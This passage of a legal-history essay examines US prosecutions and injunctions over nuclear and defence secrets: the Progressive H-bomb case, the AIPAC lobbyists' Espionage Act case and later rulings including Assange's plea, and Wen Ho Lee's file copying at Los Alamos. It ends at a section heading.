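To show that the information was hard to obtain, he pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. This argument was weak, because he also accepted that nobody could build one without a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. Countries that lacked those would have had no bomb even if every detail had been public.

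### Finding "reason to believe"

Neither Morland nor Knoll wanted to help a foreign weapons programme. Knoll told the court that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the United States. Section 2274(b) does not require a harmful purpose, but it does require reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to harm the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe this. He gave almost no separate explanation for that finding, and the findings around it concern the article's contents. He wrote that the article would be "extremely important" to a nation seeking a hydrogen bomb and could let a medium-sized nation develop one faster. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, interpret him as more or less assuming the publisher's state of mind once the government had shown that the information was potentially injurious.

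If that interpretation is right, the mental state requirement adds little. Almost any accurate account of a weapon's design could help some country, so almost anyone who published one would have reason to believe it would. Warren also moved from what the article "could" do for an unnamed nation to what its publishers had reason to believe "would" happen. The difference between those words makes section 2274(b) stricter than the Espionage Act's rules on leaks.

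There is a narrower way to defend the finding. Warren recorded that officials had warned the editors twice in early March that publication would help foreign nations. By the end of the month the editors had also seen statements to that effect from the Secretaries of State and Defense. An injunction concerns future conduct, so the question was what the editors knew by then, not what Morland had known while writing. Warren did not make this argument, and a problem with it is that officials could create the required state of mind in any publisher by sending a warning.

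Prosecutors would find the point harder to prove in a criminal trial, where they would have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant who had used only public sources could argue that he honestly and reasonably thought foreign governments had read them too.

### The vagueness objection

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The definition of Restricted Data includes "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons, which is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a physics textbook. Outsiders also cannot reliably tell which facts officials have released.

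Warren rejected the objection in a few lines, holding that the Act was neither vague nor too broad "as applied to this case" and that communicating, transmitting or disclosing data includes publishing them in a magazine. The facts made the objection easier to reject. The article was about how the bomb worked, Day's covering letter had described its contents as technical information on weapon design and manufacture, and officials had told the magazine that they objected only to certain portions. A writer who publishes without consulting the government would have a stronger case, since nobody would have told her which portions were objectionable.

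### Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers

The magazine's main defence was a constitutional objection to prior restraint, an order that stops someone from speaking or publishing. American courts distrust such orders more than punishment after publication because the public never sees the suppressed material and so cannot assess whether the order was justified.

The leading case at the time dated from June 1971, when the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers. Its short unsigned opinion held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against any prior restraint. The six justices in the majority each wrote a separate opinion. Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment allowed no such order against the press. Justice Stewart, whom Justice White joined, would have allowed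 one if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

Warren gave three reasons why *The Progressive*'s case differed from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers described events three to twenty years old. The government had shown no convincing reason why publishing them would affect national security, beyond causing some embarrassment. And in 1971 the government had no specific statute to rely on, whereas section 2274 expressly prohibited disclosing Restricted Data.

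The justices in 1971 expected more harm than the second reason implies. White wrote that he was confident publication would do substantial damage to public interests, but he still voted for the newspapers, so serious harm was not enough to justify an injunction.

The third reason is the strongest, because White had relied partly on the absence of "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization" for such an order, and section 2280 of the Atomic Energy Act expressly authorises injunctions. It is less clear whether a power over "all data" on nuclear weapons is appropriately limited, and Congress cannot remove a constitutional right by statute. Warren also wrote that the harm was so grave that he would have been justified in granting the injunction without statutory authorisation.

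Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order suppressing a newspaper but remarked that the government could surely prevent publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime. He thought technical information about the hydrogen bomb was comparable, since a nuclear war could begin without warning. The comparison is strained because an enemy can sink a troopship within days of learning when it sails, while a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years of work to build a hydrogen bomb. Warren's point about warning time concerns how fast a war could start once a country has the bomb, so it does not show that publication would do immediate damage, as Stewart's test required.

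The judge seems to have decided the matter by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Judges ought to consider how bad a mistake would be, but Warren did not estimate how much the article raised the chance of a nuclear war. If judges ignored how unlikely such a war is, its severity would outweigh any right to publish, and the government would win nearly every case about nuclear weapons in which it could show some risk.

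Warren also thought the magazine had little to lose, because the government wanted only the technical details removed and he could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. The editors saw those details as evidence for their claim that official secrecy did not work. Readers could hardly check that claim if officials had removed everything they considered secret from the article.

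### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

In May the magazine asked Warren to reconsider, citing newly discovered information, and he refused. It also appealed, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court, its lawyers took 81 days to file their opening brief and made no serious request for a faster hearing until 15 June, four days before the appeals court's summer recess. The appeals court set the hearing for 10 September. On 2 July the Supreme Court declined to order an earlier date, because the defendants had given up any right to one by waiting. A dissent argued that appeals courts must review an injunction against publication without unnecessary delay. The majority expressed no view on whether Warren's injunction was lawful.

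On 16 September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a long letter on how hydrogen bombs work. Its writer was Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who researched nuclear weapons in his spare time. The letter made essentially the same information public, which left the injunction pointless, and the government dropped its case. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint lasted six months and nineteen days in total. The Progressive ran Morland's article as its cover story in November 1979.

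The government had also damaged its own position by suing. Until March 1979 a foreign reader of Morland's work could not have known whether an amateur had got it right. The lawsuit showed that senior officials thought he had revealed something important. The Department of Energy has since followed a "no comment" policy for this reason. Its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which announced a revision of its rules, refers to the damage officials can do by commenting on published material that is or may be Restricted Data. Day's request to verify the draft had put officials in the same difficulty, because any correction, or even an objection, would have given him information.

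### What the case settled

Warren's ruling binds no other court because he was a trial judge, and only the decisions of higher courts bind other judges. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the appeal on 1 October with an entry, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), that consists of the word "dismissed" and gives no reasons. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, nevertheless writes that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent, while Zhang and Henderson describe it as not binding. Both descriptions can be true, because other judges may adopt Warren's reasoning if they find it persuasive but are free to ignore it.

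The ruling was also provisional. To get a preliminary injunction, the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning at trial, and Warren decided the question on written statements. He concluded that publishing the article "would likely" violate section 2274(b), but no court ever held that it did.

The case shows that one federal judge was willing to apply the Atomic Energy Act to a magazine and a writer with no clearance, and to stop them from publishing. It leaves open whether the Constitution allows the government to restrict information that a private person has worked out alone, and whether public facts can become Restricted Data merely because someone has combined them well. Warren quoted the definition of Restricted Data, recorded that officials considered the passages to meet it, and went on to the question of harm without defending the born-secret reading against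 its critics.

It is unclear who benefited from the lack of an appeal ruling. The government kept a statute that no higher court had narrowed. But Warren noted that many in the press had feared losing on appeal, because they thought higher courts would agree with him that publication was too risky.

### Born secret since 1979

The Energy Department has since tried to retire the phrase "born classified". "The Phrase that Won't Die", a 2006 article in the DOE Office of Classification's staff newsletter, *From the Director's Office*, told employees that the phrase no longer described new information. It said the idea had been useful in the early years, when discoveries came quickly, but officials had since declassified many subjects and written guides to the rest. It acknowledged that many critics questioned whether the government could constitutionally classify whole categories of information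 in advance, especially information produced by private industry. Others feared that doing so would stifle research.

The newsletter's suggested replacement for "born classified" was "may be classified upon review". When existing guidance does not cover new nuclear information, the department's classification director decides within 90 days whether it is Restricted Data. Staff must protect it as Restricted Data until the director decides.

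That interim protection keeps much of the old idea. The eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), as in force in July 2026, provides that new information within the definition "is presumed classified" until the director decides. The main safeguard for outsiders is that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must personally determine in writing whether information that someone has generated privately, without a government contract, is Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) also required the department to publish a notice whenever it classified such information. By Quist's account, the department first used the procedure in June 2001, for private work on separating isotopes with lasers.

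The regulations also let the classification director restrict new information in a subject that the department has declassified, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature. This exception partly matches the argument *The Progressive* made in 1979, but it would not have protected Morland's article, because the department had not declassified the design of the hydrogen bomb.

Quist doubts that regulations can change what Congress enacted. He reads the Act as letting officials release Restricted Data but not create it. If he is right, the born-secret reading still holds no matter how the department describes its procedures, and a future Secretary could rewrite those procedures.

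Zhang and Henderson also treat the doctrine as current law, and say it covers a person who derives a weapon design without access to classified sources. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. They write that the government then classified his work. But they mention Phillips and Morland partly to question whether restricting information is the right approach when outsiders can reach the same results from public material.

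On the statute's wording, a retired physicist who works out a bomb design at home possesses Restricted Data as soon as he finishes. Under the regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that his work is Restricted Data. But the presumption for new information makes no exception for private work, so he cannot safely assume that he is free to publish before one of them decides. If he asks the department, he may have to keep its answer secret. If he publishes without asking, he could become the defendant in the case that settles whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

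## Rosen and Weissman (2005–2009): people without clearance who receive secrets

Prosecutors alleged that Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman got secrets from officials responsible for protecting them, whereas Howard Morland had pieced his article together from interviews and public sources. They worked in Washington for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group. Rosen directed its work on foreign policy and Weissman was its senior Middle East analyst. Weissman had never held a clearance, and Rosen's had ended in 1982, after a period at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

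Prosecutors indicted Rosen and Weissman in 2005 under the Espionage Act, which the government had never before used against lobbyists. In August 2006, Judge T. S. Ellis III in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that the case could go ahead. He also set out what prosecutors would have to prove, and those requirements eventually ended the case.

### What prosecutors alleged

Ellis (2006), in *United States v. Rosen*, assumed for the purpose of his ruling that the facts alleged in the indictment were true. The alleged conspiracy began in April 1999, when Rosen told a foreign official that he had picked up "an extremely sensitive piece of intelligence" about terrorism in Central Asia. Two months later Weissman told the same official about a secret FBI report on the bombing that killed 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers housing complex in Saudi Arabia.

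Much of the indictment concerned Lawrence Franklin, who worked on the Iran desk at the Defense Department and had a Top Secret clearance. Franklin thought his government worried too little about Iran, and CBS News reported that he hoped leaks might push the National Security Council to change course. In February 2003 he told the two lobbyists about a classified draft of American policy towards a Middle Eastern country. In March the three men met at Washington's Union Station, moved from one restaurant to another and ended up in an empty one. A week later Franklin faxed Rosen's office a document he had written from the draft's appendix. The next day Rosen told a journalist, "I'm not supposed to know this," before discussing the information.

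At a lunch that June, Franklin told the lobbyists about possible attacks on American forces in Iraq. He said the information was highly classified and asked them not to use it. Rosen later told Weissman that this was a channel "to keep wide open insofar as possible". Weissman took Franklin to a baseball game a few days later.

The FBI then approached Franklin, who agreed to help its investigation. On 21 July 2004 he told Weissman about a foreign government's covert activity in Iraq, warning that the information was "Agency stuff" and that Weissman could get into trouble for having it. Rosen and Weissman passed the information to a foreign official and a journalist the same day. According to the Jewish Standard's *AIPAC decision a victory*, the story, which was false, was that Iranian agents planned to kill Israelis and Americans in northern Iraq. When the FBI questioned the two lobbyists,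 both denied that Franklin had ever given them classified information.

The main count charged both men with conspiracy under section 793(g). It covered Franklin's disclosures to them, which fell under subsection (d) because he held the information lawfully, and their own disclosures to others, which fell under (e). A separate count charged Rosen with aiding and abetting Franklin in sending a fax.

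### Spoken secrets

Almost all the disclosures alleged in the indictment were oral. The defence argued that "information" in section 793 must mean written or recorded information, because the same subsections punish anyone who retains it, and nobody can hand back a memory. Ellis agreed that a duty to return a memory would be absurd, but he blamed careless drafting. The 1911 act had covered "knowledge". Congress dropped that word in 1917, when it added the retention offence, and put "information" into the law in 1950 to close the gap. Prosecutors had not charged the lobbyists with retention, so the absurdity did not help the defence.

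The defence's argument about fair warning was stronger. Classified documents are marked with their classification level, often paragraph by paragraph, but spoken information has no such markings. Even if the speaker says "this is classified", the listener may not know which parts of the conversation are secret, or whether a less detailed summary would also be secret. Rosen and Weissman added that, as outsiders, they had no training in the rules on who may receive which information.

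Ellis accepted most of this but treated it as a difficulty for the prosecution. The statute punishes only people who act willfully, he reasoned, so someone who honestly did not know that the information was secret, or who was ignorant of the classification rules, would not be guilty. The vagueness of the law therefore did not make it unconstitutional. It did mean that prosecutors had to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that:

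- the information concerned military activities, intelligence gathering or foreign policy, the government held it closely, and its disclosure could injure national security;
- an executive branch rule limited who could receive it, and the recipient was outside that group;
- the defendant knew the nature of the information, including that its disclosure could do harm;
- the defendant knew that the recipient was not entitled to it;
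- the defendant knew that the disclosure was illegal and made it anyway;
- where the information was spoken, the defendant also had reason to believe that it could be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

Suppose the sonar engineer's dinner companion, who learned the detection range from her, repeats it to a reporter. Under this test, prosecutors would need evidence, beyond the disclosure itself, that he knew the Navy guarded the figure, that he understood its release could do damage, and that he knew passing it to the reporter was a crime. A warning from the engineer would help them, as Franklin's warnings helped the prosecutors of Rosen and Weissman.

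### "Reason to believe" as bad faith

Ellis read the last requirement on the list, "reason to believe", more strictly than its wording suggests. In his reading, the government must prove a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or aid a foreign government, though he allowed in passing that reckless disregard of such an effect would also count. On his account, an official who hands a reporter a secret document out of patriotism can be guilty, because willfulness is enough for documents. If the official conveys the same secret aloud, the government must also prove bad faith.

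Ellis took the idea of bad faith from *Gorin*, although the provision in that case said "is to be used" where section 793(d) and (e) say "could be used". In a footnote, he called the newer wording only "slightly less demanding". That is hard to accept, because most people who handle defence secrets have reason to believe they could help some country.

Ellis's requirement of potential harm to the United States has firmer support because it comes from *Morison*, though he made it stricter. The jury in *Morison* could convict if the material was useful to an enemy, and the statute mentions the advantage of any foreign nation. Ellis thought advantage to a foreign nation could not be enough by itself. He gave the example of a closely held secret that another country has a huge oil reserve. That country would gain from learning the secret, but the United States would lose nothing. Without the requirement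 of potential harm, he wrote, revealing it would be a crime.

This part of the ruling was the most valuable to Rosen and Weissman, because they had talked to Israeli diplomats and could say they never thought that sharing information with a friendly government would hurt the United States. Press accounts tended to overstate the requirement. JTA (2008), a Jewish news agency, wrote that prosecutors had to prove the defendants "harmed the United States". Ellis required proof that the information could do harm and that the defendants knew it could, but not that any harm had followed.

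### Why outsiders can be guilty

The government argued that espionage prosecutions never raise a First Amendment question. Ellis rejected this because gathering information about foreign policy and discussing it with officials and journalists is what the amendment mainly protects. He also thought Judge Russell's comparison with theft in Morison's case was strained when applied to people who had taken no files.

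Ellis then divided possible defendants into insiders, who hold a position of trust and have often signed an agreement to keep secrets, and outsiders like Rosen and Weissman, who had made no such promise. Congress may punish insiders for betraying that trust. Rosen and Weissman's lawyers argued that outsiders could not be prosecuted, and that the government's remedy was against the official who leaked. Ellis answered that the government would then have to "sit back and watch" as each further disclosure multiplied the damage of the first. He held that it can punish outsiders for "the unauthorized receipt and deliberate retransmission" of national defence information.

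His practical point is sound, but he had little legal authority for it, as he acknowledged. He relied mostly on the Pentagon Papers case, in which Justices Stewart, White and Marshall voted for the newspapers but said the government might be able to prosecute them later. Nobody had charged the newspapers, so those remarks were not binding, although lower courts usually take the Supreme Court's considered remarks seriously.

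If an outsider conspires with an official in the official's own offence, the ruling also makes both of them liable under section 793(g). A lobbyist who agrees with an official that the official will reveal a secret could therefore be guilty even if he never repeats it. The count about the fax came close to such a case. Prosecutors did not allege that Rosen had asked for the document, that it bore classification markings or that he ever saw it, and Franklin insisted in court that it was unclassified. Ellis still left the count for a jury because he considered these to be arguments about the evidence.

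Aftergood (2006), in *Recipients of "Leaks" May Be Prosecuted, Court Rules*, called the decision a "momentous expansion" of the government's power and asked what it meant for reporters. His example was General Antonio Taguba's classified 2004 report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The government held the report closely, and its release harmed the United States but also started a necessary public debate. Aftergood concluded that the reporters who revealed it could apparently have been prosecuted.

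Ellis had tried to guard against this. He wrote that prosecuting a newspaper over a classified document that "simply recounts official misconduct" in defence contracting would clearly violate the First Amendment. But his exception protects only disclosures that embarrass officials without doing damage. The Taguba report embarrassed officials and did damage, and because it was a document, the bad-faith requirement would not have protected the reporters either.

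### How the case collapsed

Over the next two years Ellis gave the defence more ways to use his list. On 1 November 2007 he restated what prosecutors had to prove about spoken disclosures, and the next day he authorised subpoenas for Condoleezza Rice, by then Secretary of State, and other officials. Defence lawyers said Rice had leaked the same information that Rosen and Weissman obtained. She and the prosecutors denied this, CBS News reported. If senior officials routinely gave lobbyists such information, a jury might doubt that the defendants knew it was illegal to have and repeat it. The defence also wanted evidence from J. William Leonard, who had run the office that oversees classification. Ellis ordered him to comply with a subpoena in February 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' collection of case files, *USA v. Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman ("The AIPAC Case")*.

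The government appealed in March 2008. *Appellees' Opposition to Government's Motion to Dismiss Cross-Appeal*, a filing by the lobbyists' lawyers, lists four rulings that the government wanted the Fourth Circuit to overturn. One was the August 2006 decision, even though prosecutors had formally won it. Appeals before trial are rare, and in June the court dismissed all of the government's appeal except the part about classified evidence.

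A separate statute, the Classified Information Procedures Act, requires defendants to say in advance which classified information they want to use at trial, and lets the judge replace some of it with summaries or edited versions. On 24 February 2009 the Fourth Circuit upheld Judge Ellis's decisions under the Act. It agreed that two classified documents, the "FBI Report" and the "Israeli Briefing Document", were relevant to the defence and that his substitutes for parts of them were adequate.

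FAS (2009) thought it more important that the court had left the 2006 reading of the Espionage Act in place. The court did so without endorsing that reading, because it had already dismissed the appeal against it. The reporter Josh Gerstein (2009) wrote that the defence hoped President Obama's appointees at the Justice Department would review the case and drop it, especially after the recent rulings.

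Prosecutors moved to drop the charges on 1 May 2009, a month before the trial was due to start. Their motion, quoted by FAS, cited "an unexpectedly higher evidentiary threshold". The Forward's *Prosecutors Ask Judge To Throw Out Case Against Aipac Staffers* gives the other main reason, which was that a trial might expose classified information. Dana Boente, the acting US attorney, complained that Ellis had potentially imposed a burden "not mandated by statute". His complaint had some merit for the bad-faith requirement, but less for potential damage, which judges in Virginia had to require under *Morison*.

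Franklin, the official who had disclosed the information, was the only one of the three convicted. He pleaded guilty in October 2005 to conspiring to communicate national defence information and to conspiring to give classified information to a foreign government's agent. In January 2006 Ellis sentenced him to 12 years and seven months in prison. On 11 June 2009, six weeks after the case against the lobbyists ended, Ellis reduced this to probation with ten months' confinement outside prison. Franklin had by then cooperated for years.

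### How later judges divided

No appeals court has reviewed the reasoning in *Rosen*, so other trial judges were free to reject it. The next defendants to rely on it had all held clearances, which made it easier to reject.

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had been in contact with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with keeping classified documents at home. Judge Richard Bennett in Maryland refused to dismiss the charges in 2011. He held that the "reason to believe" clause applied only to intangible information, so prosecutors did not have to satisfy it for documents. This agreed with what Ellis had written, but it meant that the most protective part of *Rosen* did not help Drake. The prosecution collapsed anyway that June, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence and received a year's probation.

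John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, faced charges over information rather than documents. In 2012 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who sat in the same courthouse as Ellis, ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he had reason to believe the information could do harm, not that he acted in bad faith. Kiriakou soon pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's identity, a crime under a law other than the Espionage Act, and received a 30-month prison sentence.

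Brinkema's reading fits the text of section 793 better than Ellis's does. It also works for insiders, who learn from briefings and signed agreements what could do harm. She did not have to decide how the clause applies to someone who has received no briefing and signed no agreement.

The sharpest break with Rosen came in the Washington case of Stephen Kim, a State Department adviser accused of telling a Fox News reporter what American intelligence expected North Korea to do. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected his constitutional challenges in August 2011, though she called one of them, based on the Constitution's narrow definition of treason, "compelling and eloquent". FAS (2011) reported that Kim could still argue at trial that the information was already public or wrongly classified.

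Kim then asked Kollar-Kotelly to adopt the rule in *Morison* that disclosure must be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy. His lawyers repeated Ellis's warning that without this rule the government could punish people for discussing information it had no compelling reason to keep secret. Prosecutors replied that section 793(d) "does not require the United States to prove any harm, whether potential or not" (quoted in FAS 2013). Fourth Circuit decisions such as *Morison* do not bind judges in Washington, and on 30 May 2013 Kollar-Kotelly agreed with the prosecutors. She refused to reconsider in October.

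She did keep the statute's own requirement. Emptywheel (2013), a national security blog, noted that prosecutors still had to show that Kim reasonably believed the information could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. For spoken secrets, her ruling shifted attention from the information's potential effects to what the defendant had reason to believe about them.

The effect is greater for documents, because courts do not usually apply the "reason to believe" clause to them. Without the damage requirement from *Morison*, a person could be guilty of willfully passing on a secret defence document even if it could do no damage and he had no reason to think it would. Two of the three judges in *Morison* had relied on that requirement to answer First Amendment objections, and Ellis thought the law could not constitutionally apply to outsiders without it. Kim was an insider,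 so Kollar-Kotelly did not have to address that problem. Kim pleaded guilty in 2014 and received a 13-month sentence, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

The investigation of Kim also extended to the reporter he had talked to, James Rosen (not the lobbyist). In 2010 an FBI agent told a court there was probable cause to believe that Rosen had broken section 793(d) as an accomplice or co-conspirator, because he had asked Kim for secrets and encouraged him to provide them. The court let the FBI search Rosen's emails. The affidavit caused an outcry when it became public in 2013, and prosecutors never charged Rosen. It relied on the theory Ellis had accepted against the lobbyists, that an outsider can share in the guilt of the official who talks to him.

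### Assange and asking for secrets

Prosecutors later used the same theory against Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks. A grand jury charged him in 2019 with 17 counts under the Espionage Act, mainly over the files that Chelsea Manning had sent him. Assange spent five years in a British prison fighting extradition. On 26 June 2024, he pleaded guilty in a federal court on Saipan to one count under section 793(g) of conspiring with Manning to obtain and disclose national defence information. Judge Ramona Manglona sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in prison, and he flew home.

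Assange sought secrets as well as receiving them. According to prosecutors, WikiLeaks published a list of its "most wanted" leaks, and when Manning told Assange that she had nothing left to send, he encouraged her to keep looking. Because conspiracy requires an agreement, his case differs from that of a reporter who receives a document unsolicited. It differs less clearly from that of a reporter who asks an official for one, as national security reporters routinely do. Assange told the court that he had been working as a journalist when he encouraged his source, and that he had believed the First Amendment protected him.

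The count rested partly on section 793(c), which punishes people who receive defence documents. Prosecutors alleged that Assange knew Manning was breaking the espionage laws, but did not allege that he meant to injure the United States. They therefore relied on the strict reading of that subsection, a reading Edgar and Schmidt had urged courts to avoid. A contested trial would have forced a judge to choose between the two readings.

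A guilty plea does not require that choice. A court sets precedent when it decides a disputed point of law, but a judge accepting a plea checks only that the defendant understands what he is admitting and that the admitted facts fit the charge. Neither side in Saipan asked Manglona to decide whether the First Amendment protects a publisher who solicits secrets. A ruling from her would not have bound other courts anyway.

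The agreement also ended the proceedings in which judges might have answered that question. The government dropped its remaining charges, including three that concerned publication alone. The High Court in London had given Assange permission to appeal, partly over whether an American court would let a foreigner rely on the First Amendment, but the appeal was never heard. Mulligan and Elsea found in 2023 that the United States had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving and publishing leaked information. Any news organisation prosecuted for this in future will still be able to make every argument that Assange gave up.

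## Wen Ho Lee, the Mascheronis and the Toebbes: insiders with Restricted Data

Wen Ho Lee had his own access to secrets, whereas Rosen, Weissman and Assange depended on someone inside the government to give them secrets. He held a Q clearance and worked in X Division, the part of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that designs hydrogen bombs. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, including 39 under the Atomic Energy Act that each carried a possible life sentence. Nine months later he pleaded guilty to a single Espionage Act count and was released, and the judge apologised to him.

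The government had more success prosecuting two married couples, Pedro and Marjorie Mascheroni, whom it charged in 2010, and Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, whom it charged in 2021. All four pleaded guilty to Restricted Data offences. In both cases an FBI agent had posed as a foreign official and collected evidence of what the couple intended to do with the secrets, whereas nobody ever established what Lee intended to do with his.

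### Copying files at Los Alamos

Staff called the secure side of the laboratory's computers red and the open side green. According to the *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, Lee marked classified files as unclassified in 1993 and 1994 so that he could move them from red to green. He ended up with 19 archives on the open side, containing programs that simulate the two stages of a hydrogen bomb, data on how materials behave inside one, and files with the exact dimensions of particular weapons.

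Lee's own computer could not write to tape, so he used a colleague's computer outside the secure area to copy 17 of the archives to nine portable tapes. In 1997, when X Division allowed tape drives on secure machines, he copied the current version of a weapon design program directly from the secure (red) side to a tenth tape. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told senators in their *Statement for the Record* (2000) that the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days and that the files were equivalent to 400,000 pages.

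The FBI found the copies while investigating its suspicion that Lee had given China information about an American warhead, the W-88. It never showed that he had. In March 1999 the laboratory dismissed him, and agents searching his office found a list of the files. Seven of the ten tapes were missing, and his lawyers said they no longer existed.

### Fifty-nine counts

Prosecutors brought one count for each of the 19 archives and four for each of the ten tapes.

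| Counts | Section | Alleged act | Alleged mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 2276, Atomic Energy Act | Tampering with, altering and concealing the archives | Intent to injure the United States and to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life |
| 20–29 | 2276, Atomic Energy Act | Removing the tapes | Same as counts 1–19 | Life |
| 30–39 | 2275, Atomic Energy Act | Acquiring the files on the tapes | Same as counts 1–19 | Life |
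| 40–49 | 793(c), Espionage Act | Obtaining the tapes | Purpose of obtaining defence information, and knowledge or reason to believe that he would unlawfully keep the tapes | 10 years |
| 50–59 | 793(e), Espionage Act | Keeping the tapes | Willfully | 10 years |

The government had no evidence that Lee had shown the files to anyone, which ruled out a charge of communicating Restricted Data under section 2274. The Atomic Energy Act does not criminalise merely keeping such data, so prosecutors had to treat his copying as tampering, removing and acquiring.

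The charges fit Lee's conduct awkwardly. His copying left the laboratory's originals on the secure system, so the tampering counts depended on his false "unclassified" marking, and the removal counts depended on treating a new copy as a removed document. His clearance already let him use the secure system, so his lawyers could have argued that he "acquired" nothing by copying what he could read. The case ended before any court decided these points.

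The counts under section 793(c) alleged that when Lee made each tape, he knew or had reason to believe that he would keep it in violation of section 793(e). They did not allege that he meant to harm anyone. Prosecutors read 793(c) strictly, as they later did against Assange, and treated Lee as both the source and the recipient.

### Why intent was hard to prove

Judge James Parker first heard the evidence that December, when Lee asked for release before trial. In *United States v. Lee* (Parker, 1999), he wrote that the government had direct evidence of what Lee had done but no direct evidence that he intended to harm the United States or help another country. Parker accepted that there was circumstantial evidence of such intent, since the files were extremely sensitive, Lee had copied them secretively and for no work-related reason, and he had had suspicious contacts with Chinese weapons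 scientists. Parker denied the request, and Lee stayed in jail.

By the following August the circumstances looked more ambiguous. Parker's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000) for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico records a disagreement between two eminent weapons scientists. John Richter, who had worked at Los Alamos for 40 years, said stupidity was the best explanation he could find. Paul Robinson thought the tapes showed far too much care for that. He said that someone had assembled a complete portfolio of how to design nuclear weapons, and that he could not think of one excuse for it.

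Other details helped Lee. He had given the files obvious names and left them on the open system for years, apparently knowing that the laboratory ran software to detect unusual activity. When he deleted them, he asked the computer help desk how to do it. The FBI's lead agent, Robert Messemer, also had to correct his incorrect December testimony that Lee had told his colleague he wanted to copy a résumé.

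In July 2000 the government also suggested that Lee's motive may have been to improve his chances of a job abroad. Parker considered this less sinister than the treachery that prosecutors had implied in December. The theory was also harder to fit to the statute. Lee would have intended to give a foreign country an advantage if he planned to hand weapon codes to its government's laboratory in return for a job, even if he cared only about the salary, but not if he wanted the tapes just as a record of his own work. Messemer conceded that there was no evidence Lee had sent any job letters, though Reno and Freeh later insisted that there was.

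They also argued that Lee's efforts to conceal what he had done showed criminal intent. He had begun deleting files three days after an FBI interview, and he had removed the classification markings from documents in his office. After losing access to X Division he tried 18 times to get back in, once at 3.30 in the morning on Christmas Eve. This is good evidence that he knew he had broken the rules, and it strongly supports a charge of willful retention under section 793(e). It is much weaker evidence of whom, if anyone, he meant to help, which the Atomic Energy Act counts depended on.

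In their *Motion for Discovery of Materials Related to Selective Prosecution* (Holscher, Myers and colleagues, 2000), Lee's lawyers pointed out that the laboratory had designated the files "protect as restricted data", a marking that ranked below Confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *China* also describes the information as not classified at the time. Reno and Freeh replied that the Energy Department had told them it was Secret Restricted Data.

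A file's marking makes no difference under the born-secret reading of the Act, but a low marking could still have helped Lee with a jury, as evidence that he thought the files were less important.

### The plea and the apology

On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to count 57, which charged him under section 793(e) with keeping one tape. He told the court that he had known he was not allowed to have the tape outside X Division and had kept it willfully. He also swore that he had never intended to pass the tapes to anyone. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. The agreement fixed his sentence at the 278 days he had already served and required him to answer questions under oath for ten days about what had happened to the tapes.

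Reno and Freeh said their overriding reason for accepting the deal was to find the tapes. Shortly before the plea hearing, Lee had disclosed that he had made copies, so 14 or more tapes might be missing. They acknowledged that the case had also become harder to try. Messemer's errors had damaged his credibility. On 1 August 2000, Parker had also ruled for the defence on Lee's first notice under the Classified Information Procedures Act, and Reno and Freeh thought the ruling would have exposed weapons secrets at a public trial. They still maintained that they could have proved every count.

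Parker was sceptical. At the plea hearing, he remarked that the government had agreed to free Lee shortly before it was due to give the court a large volume of documents (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000). Some of the material Parker had ordered it to produce concerned Lee's claim that officials had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former counterintelligence chief, supported that claim in a sworn statement. Reno and Freeh denied it, and a Senate subcommittee later called it unfounded.

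Judge Parker then apologised for "the unfair manner you were held in custody by the Executive Branch". Lee had spent months in solitary confinement, at first let out for one hour a week to see his family. Parker said the government had led him astray in December. He also wanted to know why it had brought 39 Atomic Energy Act counts and then dropped them all.

In the same speech as his apology, Parker told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, that 278 days was not an unjust sentence, and that he had faced some risk of conviction at trial. The apology was therefore not an exoneration, though it is often remembered as one.

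The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) accepted the government's description of the files as extremely sensitive and accused Lee of lying repeatedly to investigators. But it also criticised the government, judging the plea agreement only marginally better for tracing the tapes than what the government could have had before it jailed him.

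### The Mascheronis and the false Venezuelan

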